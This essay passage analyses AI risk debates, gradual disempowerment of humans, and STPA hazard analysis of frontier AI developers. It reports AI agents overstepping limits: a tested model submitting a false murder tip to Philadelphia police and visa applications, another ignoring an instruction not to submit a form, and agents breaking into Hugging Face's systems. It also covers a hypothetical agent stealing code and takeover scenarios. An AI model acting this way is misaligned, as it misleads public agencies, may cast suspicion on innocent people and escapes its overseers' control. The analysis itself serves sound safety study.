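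Resilience against human attackers also does not address all of the catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project notes that defensive AI does not help if the defenders' own systems are pursuing the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of catastrophe the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that further research might show the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that many people treated a COVID-19 pandemic as speculative in early 2020, when preparation would have been most useful. Despite this disagreement, both sides favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

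### What the evidence from workplaces supports

AI adoption looks fast when measured by the share of people who have used it and slow when measured by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, twice the share that used personal computers three years after their launch. But AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If it made those hours about 25% more productive, labour productivity would have risen by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Much better AI could raise the 25% figure even if nobody used it for longer.

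The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, so averages and cautious hospitals are the wrong things to study. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed the institutions meant to slow it down. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't lost any work to it, so these figures are stronger evidence against the claim that institutions keep AI out of sensitive decisions than against the forecast about jobs.

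Formal adoption is slower and varies widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found modest effects on productivity and employment across the economy, much smaller than those in experiments. It suggested slow reorganisation as a likely reason.

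These findings fit more than one forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that electricity also produced no measurable productivity gains for decades, so weak early effects don't rule out a later surge. Future AI might help companies install it, train their staff and redesign their work, in which case past delays would be a poor guide to future ones.

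Software engineering is a better test, because few regulations slow the use of AI there. Narayanan said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) that AI was already writing most code while the number of employed software engineers was still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) explains this by dividing knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up execution, but someone still has to choose the problem, check the product and take responsibility when it fails.

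Narayanan estimates that each of the three layers takes up about a third of an engineer's work. If AI reduced the time for execution to zero, two engineers could do the work of three. Employment would then fall by a third unless demand for software rose by half or the other two layers grew. Narayanan thinks the other two layers have grown.

This is good evidence against the idea that jobs disappear as soon as AI can do their central task. But it doesn't support the claim that diffusion is slow, because AI spread quickly in software. The rest of their job and demand for more software protected the engineers. Radiology is similar. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

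Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, asked whether new companies built around AI could do without much of this human judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor believe better AI alone won't remove the need for it. The employment figures can't settle this, because they mostly describe companies whose structures predate the technology.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises the more basic objection that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and doesn't show that AI belongs in the same category as electricity. AI could take 50 years to spread and still replace human thought in a way that no earlier machine did. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

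Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already answered a version of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their core thesis is that a long chain of causes separates AI's abilities from its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. By "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. They call the thesis a very weak claim, and it is hard to disagree with in that form. But it doesn't imply that the chain takes decades to work through and, like the checkpoints argument, it doesn't show that people will use their chances well. Those predictions need separate evidence for each industry and each kind of harm.

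### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places the lab on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis how seriously they take the bottlenecks that come after AI gains a new ability.

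People who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks are at the top left. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, and the critics therefore focus on slowing the technology down. People at the bottom right understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want to protect them from AI. The lab belongs at the top right, where Kapoor and colleagues think there are few people.

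They summarise their position in four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's abilities, will determine how fast society changes.
- Institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Managing the risks requires many defences, of which aligning AI with human goals is only one. Resilience is the most neglected and should become central.

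Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the 2025 essay already allowed that AI might speed up research without limit. The essay suggested that a gradual increase in automation was more likely, but said that its argument about slow impacts would hold either way. The new lab plans to measure progress towards self-improvement regularly to give early warning.

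The third thesis makes it harder to rely on slow institutions for protection, because Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the bottlenecks. If AI discovers drugs faster than doctors can test them, for example, they want to know whether clinical trials could be quicker. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Reforms like these could save many lives, but they would also shorten the delay that gives drivers and other workers time to adapt.

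### When a model never leaves its developer

The argument from slow diffusion is weakest for a model that only its developer uses. Such a model displaces few workers beyond the developer's own staff, because no other employer has it, but it could still contribute to a catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project builds its main objection on this case. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use the technology and can try a new model as soon as it works. If the model improves AI research, it helps build a better model, which improves the research further. The resulting superintelligence could help overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it does not address that part of the scenario.

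AI developers have been quick to adopt their own systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Neither example shows how much of the research AI could do alone.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without human help. But the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agent's versions, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agent had abandoned its most ambitious ideas within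 ten hours, responded to criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of its budget unspent. When the team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

The result is useful but limited. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own methods. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a clear numerical score, such as training a small model more efficiently. It is unclear how far such tasks alone can advance AI.

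In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that research may slow down at whatever step AI can't speed up. They cite Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Making half of the work 100 times faster only doubles the overall speed. Making 90% of the work 100 times faster speeds up the whole about 9 times, and making 99% that much faster speeds it up about 50 times. The formula therefore supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument only while a substantial part of the research resists automation. The outside estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9-fold could mean a very large gain on roughly half of the work or a modest gain on all of it, which have very different implications for what happens next.

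Narayanan and Kapoor answer more generally that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on an AI system's power, such as its access to money and factories, lie outside the system. These limits constrain a model that its developer has isolated from the world, but developers also give models computers, credentials and network access so that the models can do useful work. OpenAI's agents were still in internal training and tests when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

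If internal use doesn't count as deployment, that incident contradicts the claim that risks arise only at deployment. If it does count, the claim can still be true, but deployment can begin as soon as a developer's staff switch the model on, before the slow procedures of hospitals, insurers and licensing boards can help. Protection then depends on the developer's own controls, anyone with the authority to inspect them, and the security of any outside systems the model can reach.

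## Gradual disempowerment, where displacement weakens institutions themselves

Companies, regulators and courts may limit what AI does, but AI could also change those institutions. If governments and companies no longer need people's work, they may have less reason to listen to people, and the institutions that limit the risks of catastrophe and job displacement could weaken without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could end in catastrophe even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power.

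### The argument in five premises

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all these roles, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. The ways in which people deliberately steer these systems, such as voting and choosing what to buy, then lose much of their force.
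4. Losses in one system spread to the others.
5. Eventually people can no longer recover their influence.

People influence an economy when they strike or boycott a company, but they also influence it because it needs their work and spending. Shops sell coffee at a price ordinary customers can pay because those customers earn wages, and they earn wages because other businesses need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every modern economy so far has had it.

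Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is part of why governments built schools and extended political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work of the army, police and civil service, elections might continue, but few people would be left inside the state who could refuse an order.

The argument also covers culture. In the past, a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, cited the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep a harmful belief going even if it had no healthy believers.

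The fourth premise is a reason to doubt that one system will rescue another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money while the government depended less on them, so the arrangement would work only if the government stayed responsive. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

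Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards didn't fall. That threshold is lower than the one in *AI Survival Stories*, where AI holding political power does not by itself count as destruction.

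### Job losses as a cause of catastrophe

Job losses from AI could contribute to catastrophe, though many writers treat the two as separate problems. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a financial crisis in which layoffs reduce consumer demand, and calls this kind of crisis and loss of control "logically independent". Either could happen without the other, but that doesn't rule out a causal link. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes such a link for gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy as a result.

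The link matters for policy because preventing displacement would also reduce the risk of a permanent loss of influence. Suppose that mass displacement has a 50% chance of happening, and that the chance of that loss is 15% if displacement happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 10%, and preventing displacement would cut it to 5%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities.

The mechanism doesn't require an economic crisis either. In relative disempowerment, GDP grows quickly and the government may pay generous benefits, so the warning signs of Chen's crisis might never appear.

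Gradual disempowerment also complicates the counterfactual test of an institution's effect. If displacement weakens a regulator, an estimate of how much that regulator reduces risk today may be much too high for a year when most voters have no job.

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on the same theme, objected that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to get rid of people, so a sudden takeover would come before the gradual decline had gone very far. Duvenaud partly agrees. He expects gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military runs on AI, and then a faster loss of power such as a coup. Displacement would still contribute to the catastrophe by leaving people less able to prevent the coup.

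### Two states with the same constitution

Two hypothetical countries, W and P, have identical constitutions and yearly budgets of $200 billion. W raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. P raises 80% from taxes on the profits of five AI companies of equal size, and 10% from taxes on wages.

If a tenth of all paid work stopped for a year because people went on strike or emigrated, W would lose about $16 billion and P about $2 billion. P's government would lose $32 billion if one of the companies moved abroad, so its ministers have a much stronger reason to keep the companies happy than to settle a strike.

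The two governments also have different reasons to pay for education. Suppose $10,000 of training raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $40,000, which the government taxes at 30%. W gets $12,000 back, while P gets nothing if AI would have done the work anyway. Parents in P can still vote for better schools, but the finance ministry no longer has a financial reason to support them.

Both governments have to win elections and need someone to enforce the result. If P's judges, police and soldiers are still people, its citizens keep considerable influence despite the tax system. If P has automated those jobs too, its citizens have little to rely on except the constitution. The argument is therefore much stronger for a country that has automated its security forces than for one that has automated only its office work.

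Real governments start closer to W, and they wouldn't turn into P automatically. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models automation in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, mostly because income shifts to lightly taxed capital.

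A government that left its tax rates alone would get a budget problem instead of an oil state's easy income. To get that kind of income, it would have to tax capital more heavily, and the owners would probably resist. Foreign ownership would make this harder. If foreigners supplied all the new capital, the deficit would rise even if the government froze public services.

### Oil states and the intelligence curse

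A rentier state is a country that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Countries rich in such resources have often had slow growth and poverty, a pattern known as the resource curse. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this idea to AI. It argues that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will get no return on educating or employing people, and will stop investing in them.

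They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil producers still need some workers, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers, and it won't run out.

Not all resource-rich states suffer from the "resource curse." According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Yet Norway has saved over $300,000 per person in a national fund, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day, a difference that the two states' similar shares of resource revenue can't explain.

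Outcomes also differ among autocracies with similar resource income per person, such as Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child mortality from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

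Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the Gulf monarchies' welfare states to credible threats of revolt. They doubt such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

Norway is a more hopeful case. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) describe it as the prime example of a country that achieved high growth and low inequality despite its resources. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that governments should decide how to share AI income before most of it arrives. *Token Taxes* similarly urges governments to pass a tax on AI use while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

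But Norway is only a partial counterexample. Most of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its hospitals, army and oil platforms still need people. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large source of easy income, but it is little evidence of whether they would survive if almost nobody's work were worth paying for.

### Does being needed protect people?

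Being needed helps people only if they can also refuse to cooperate, which usually requires some freedom to organise. North Korea's government needs workers and soldiers but treats them terribly, and slave owners depended on the people they enslaved.

*Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* attributes citizens' influence since industrialisation to factors including strikes, broad tax bases and the need for sacrifices in war, but concedes that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that institutions may already have been failing people before AI arrived. The first premise is therefore plausible only with the word "partly" in it. If being needed is one of several supports for democracy, AI could remove it and the others might still hold.

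The second premise requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely for decades. Economists add that even people who are worse than machines at everything can usually sell some work at some wage. Duvenaud replies that employing people also has costs, such as supervision and mistakes, and that businesses wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. These costs are a good reason to expect some people to become unemployable, but they would have to exceed the value of nearly everyone's work for the premise to hold in full.

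### Ownership, votes and welfare

People could lose their wages but keep their property, a possibility central to the researcher Tom Davidson's critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why politicians couldn't win elections by promising to feed people instead of building more AI.

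Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits can't earn back what they lose, as a worker can. They also point out that people can keep formal ownership of something after losing control of it. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, which resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual decline.

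Davidson's objection is convincing against the claim that every human will lose power. It is much less reassuring for people who own little, because Davidson accepts that a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up with most of the power. Davidson considers this far more likely than everyone losing power, but most citizens might hardly notice the difference between the two outcomes.

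Voting could protect people who have no capital. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could support those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but they worry that politicians will rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain existing ones, until voters and ministers have little control over the details.

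Existing welfare states provide some evidence that votes can protect people who have little other leverage. Retired people rarely strike or fight in wars, yet governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions. But votes may not be the only reason, since pensioners paid taxes for decades and their working children expect the same treatment later. No democracy has yet had to support an electorate in which hardly anyone works or expects to.

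Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least at first. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, although people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Governments could save money by linking benefits to prices. Recipients could then buy as much as before, but their share of a growing economy would shrink every year. This is close to relative disempowerment.

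### What aligned AI could do

If AI systems faithfully served their users, those users could ask the AI whether they were about to lose control and what to do about it. Davidson thinks this would protect at least the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies. He argues that they should be able to coordinate because there are only a few dozen of them, and that no one has explained in detail why they would compete until they had all lost power. He also argues that letting AI make decisions isn't bad in itself, because an aligned system might decide better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise argues that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules.

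Duvenaud calls aligned AI the biggest reason for hope but gives two reasons why it might fail. Good advice doesn't guarantee cooperation, just as people can see a war coming and still fail to stop it. Governments also may not let citizens have fully loyal AI, since many would want to restrict a system that would help its user organise an extremely effective protest. Officials might then have obedient AI while everyone else had a weaker version.

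It also matters whom the AI serves. A tax agency's AI could be loyal to the agency, the minister or the taxpayers, whose interests differ. If it served the agency, the minister might end up signing whatever it produced. Davidson asks why ministers wouldn't notice this and change the system's goals. They might, if they understood what was happening and if rival agencies or countries weren't gaining an advantage by leaving their own systems alone.

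Despite his doubts, Davidson describes a scenario in which nearly everyone loses influence. About 20 leading companies compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. People who want truthful AI can still buy it, but they deploy less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario is more concrete than most of the original paper, but it depends on somewhat misaligned AI. Davidson thinks millions of AI systems working on alignment might fix the misalignment before it does much harm.

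### Whether people could reverse it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs, or expect to, may form movements, win elections or sabotage the technology. Davidson adds that a slow process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand it and respond.

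Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put those who resist at a disadvantage. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not, and an automated police force might stop a protest before it had any effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes another obstacle, which is that governments concentrate on visible crises while the capacity to recover disappears. For example, a ministry that has used AI for 20 years may have nobody left who could write a budget.

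These are reasons to expect recovery to be difficult, but the claim that the loss of influence would be permanent is much stronger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. No country has tested the last premise, that the loss is permanent, because every government so far has needed people. That premise has the least evidence of the five, and without it the problem would be serious and political but not existential.

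Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, questioned whether the outcome would even be bad, comparing it to aristocrats' loss of influence during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. But that influence went mostly to other people, and when people judge that change, they usually give those people's interests more weight than the aristocrats' loss of status. The comparison depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter in the same way.

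### Signs that the process is under way

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately in each system. The table combines their measures with Drago and Laine's figures for public revenue.

| Area | What to measure | What would suggest disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income, and spending by AI without human approval | Labour's share falls well below 60% in the US, and AI makes most major company decisions |
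| Public revenue | Taxes on AI profits compared with taxes on wages | Dependence approaches that of Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75% of revenue; all corporate taxes provided 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022 |
| Law and security | The complexity of laws, and the role of AI in courts, police and armies | People can't understand laws without AI, and security forces can act without human cooperation |
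| Culture | The share of popular material that AI produces | AI increasingly makes and selects culture for other AI |

Heavy use of AI doesn't by itself show that people are being disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI, points out that following a chatbot's advice is harmless in many cases. The concern is advice that distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. Falling wages don't show disempowerment either, because the third premise is about what happens to people's political influence afterwards. If wage income shrank for years and governments kept raising benefits in response to elections, that would be good evidence against the argument. If benefits instead stagnated despite clear majorities for raising them, the argument would look much stronger.

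*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures more precisely who decides. It considers how many decisive coalitions there are, how small they can be and who belongs to them. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question by agreeing.

On a board of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible three-member majorities, all of them human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If they take over three, the two remaining humans cannot decide anything without an AI system's vote, and the three AI systems can decide everything without a human's. The third replacement therefore matters far more than the first, although each would look like the same small change.

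The count can also miss a loss of influence, because five human members may keep all their votes while an AI system chooses which proposals reach them. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way to lose power. Their model ends with a single smallest coalition that decides every question. That coalition could consist of AI systems or a few powerful people, so the measure would also detect the outcome Davidson fears most.

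One recommendation is that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A benefits office, for example, could try to process a week's claims without AI. If the staff who knew how to do this have left, the office can no longer do it, even if the law still gives a human official the final say.

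## Modelling organisations and regulators as control loops

A benefits office that can no longer process claims without AI has lost control of its own work, even though no equipment has failed and nobody has disobeyed an order. Safety engineers have studied similar problems in aviation, rail and nuclear power. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a way to model companies and regulators as controllers that, like an autopilot, act on something and need feedback on the results. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers applied her methods to frontier AI developers.

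### Accidents as failures of control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when a system moves outside its safe limits and nobody brings it back. This can happen even if every part works as its designers intended, because the problem may lie in how the parts interact. Investigators using many older methods look instead for the part that failed, such as a valve or a line of code.

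A railway signaller takes a control action by setting a signal to stop or go. The trains are the controlled process, and reports of their positions are feedback. The signaller uses the reports to form a picture of the line, which Leveson calls a process model. If a repair crew walks onto the track with another department's permission, and nobody is responsible for telling the signaller, the signaller can follow every rule and still send a train towards the crew.

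Controllers also form hierarchies. A manager controls the signaller, and a rail regulator controls the manager's company. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hierarchy that runs from the AI system up through managers and executives to regulators and the law.

### The four steps of a hazard analysis

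System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to look for problems before an accident. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as a train and a repair crew sharing a track. Inverting it gives a safety constraint, which is that they must never share one.
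2. Map who controls what, which actions they can take and what feedback they receive.
3. Work out how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone might take each unsafe action, or why a correct action might have no effect.

In the third step, the analyst considers four possibilities for every control action:

- **Not given:** the signaller never sets the signal to stop while the crew is on the track.
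- **Wrongly given:** the signaller sends a train onto the crew's track.
- **Badly timed:** the signal changes to stop after the train has passed it.
- **Wrong duration:** the signaller stops the train but lets it go before the crew has left.

Investigators use a companion method, CAST, to analyse past accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis among the events studied with CAST. It also cites a trial of STPA at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but Google made this judgement after the incidents, when important defects are easier to recognise.

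### What analysts found in AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside a developer and might try to steal the company's code. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because the company is rushing to finish the research. The security staff can't overrule the research managers and wrongly believe that closer monitoring will be enough. The team has accurate feedback and a working off switch, so better detection would not solve the problem.

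The earlier safety argument that Mylius analysed was only a sketch and wasn't meant to cover every risk. The comparison therefore shows that STPA can reveal organisational causes that a mainly technical argument leaves out. Mylius doesn't claim that STPA works better than other systematic methods, and the comparison doesn't show that it does.

Barrett and colleagues compiled a more general list of reasons why people might fail to control an AI system. Several concern organisations:

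- Regulators set no usable limits, perhaps because governments and companies can't agree on them.
- The limits were suitable at first, but the technology has changed.
- Managers know they should switch a system off, but the company depends on it for revenue or an essential service.
- Officials relax the limits after a period without accidents, which may have been luck.
- People take longer to decide than the AI system takes to do harm.

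Dependence is the reason most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because people who depend on a system may be unwilling to stop it even when they have the authority to. However, Barrett and colleagues analysed only the simplest arrangement, in which people directly control a system containing AI. They noted that regulators influence the limits those people apply, but didn't analyse how regulators control companies.

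Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) came closer to modelling a whole company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used published safety policies, risk reports and laws to reconstruct a generic frontier developer that uses AI coding agents internally, then analysed it with STPA and two related methods. They found nobody named in these documents as responsible for four tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model. They found an executive who could approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with a matching power to reduce its use.

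Developers may have given someone the power to stop a model without publishing the details. The lack of published details is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check who has that power, but weak evidence that nobody does.

One of the study's safety constraints is that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or limit what the model can do. This makes a particular company responsible for closing the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. But a company that underestimates its model will believe it is complying when it isn't. Upgrades are especially risky because the model changes all at once, while the safeguards may still suit the old one.

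Safeguards can also weaken gradually. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while AI produces more work. Each decision may be sensible, but pressure to work faster encourages all of them, so several safeguards can weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues inferred this pattern from public documents and had no operational data to show whether it happens.

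### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident in 2026 involved every level of such a control structure, from a government to a public website. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages on 18 July. One was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, then submitted the form.

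The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and related cases, and described their real-world effect as minimal.

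In the first step of STPA, the losses to prevent could include wasted police time and suspicion falling on an innocent person. The hazard is that a model can send false information to a public agency without anyone noticing. The constraints are that a model under test must not send such information and that, if it does, the developer must warn the agency before anyone acts on it.

The table covers the second step.

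| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback about the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal and state governments | AI developers | Laws, orders and penalties | None before Anthropic's disclosures in October |
| Anthropic | The model during the test | Instructions, web access and stopping the test | Test records, in which Anthropic found the tip after 72 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The website's form | Entering and submitting text | The website's response |
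| Philadelphia police | The handling of tips | Filtering, forwarding and investigating | The text, with no sign that AI had written it |

The police gave Anthropic no direct feedback. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Even an officer who suspected that AI had written the tip would therefore not have known which company to call.

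In the third step, Anthropic's control actions provide an example of each possibility:

- **Not given:** The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It did not rule out submitting forms.
- **Wrongly given:** Anthropic let the model act on randomly selected real websites, whose owners had not agreed to take part.
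- **Badly timed:** Anthropic stopped the test more than two months after the tip.
- **Wrong duration:** Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. Restoring access too soon would be unsafe.

A clearer instruction might not have been enough. ITmedia describes another case in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to complete a form without submitting it. The model submitted the form anyway because it wrongly expected another confirmation page.

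The fourth step is to explain why the feedback came so late. Anthropic began reviewing test records on 23 July, only five days after the tip, but it first focused on cybersecurity tests without internet access and later widened the review to tests on live websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another search, for unreleased models that had escaped from their test environments. Even if it had worked perfectly, that search would have missed the tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been released and was using web access that Anthropic had given it.

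Anthropic had also missed an earlier warning. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing submitted a visa application on the State Department's public website in May, followed by 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had noticed the May application, it could have changed its tests about two months before the false tip.

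### Whether a reporting law would have helped

The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72 of those days. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a deadline that starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so it could not have shortened that 72-day delay.

The law probably didn't cover the tip anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, not a false tip in a spam folder. Even a reportable incident would have gone to California's emergency services office, which isn't responsible for murder investigations in Philadelphia.

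On 9 October, White House officials said that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi and colleagues note that the officials did not explain how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The demand is broader than California's law, but companies can disclose only the incidents they find.

A duty to check test records would have shortened the main delay. If Anthropic had found the tip within a week and then taken the same nine days to notify the police, the police would have known by 3 August. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery, with no duty to check the records, would have saved only about eight days.

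The police's spam filter prevented the tip from doing more harm. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it, so it's unclear whether a more convincing false tip would have reached a detective. This is too little evidence to count the filter as a dependable safeguard against AI models.

### Gaps without probabilities

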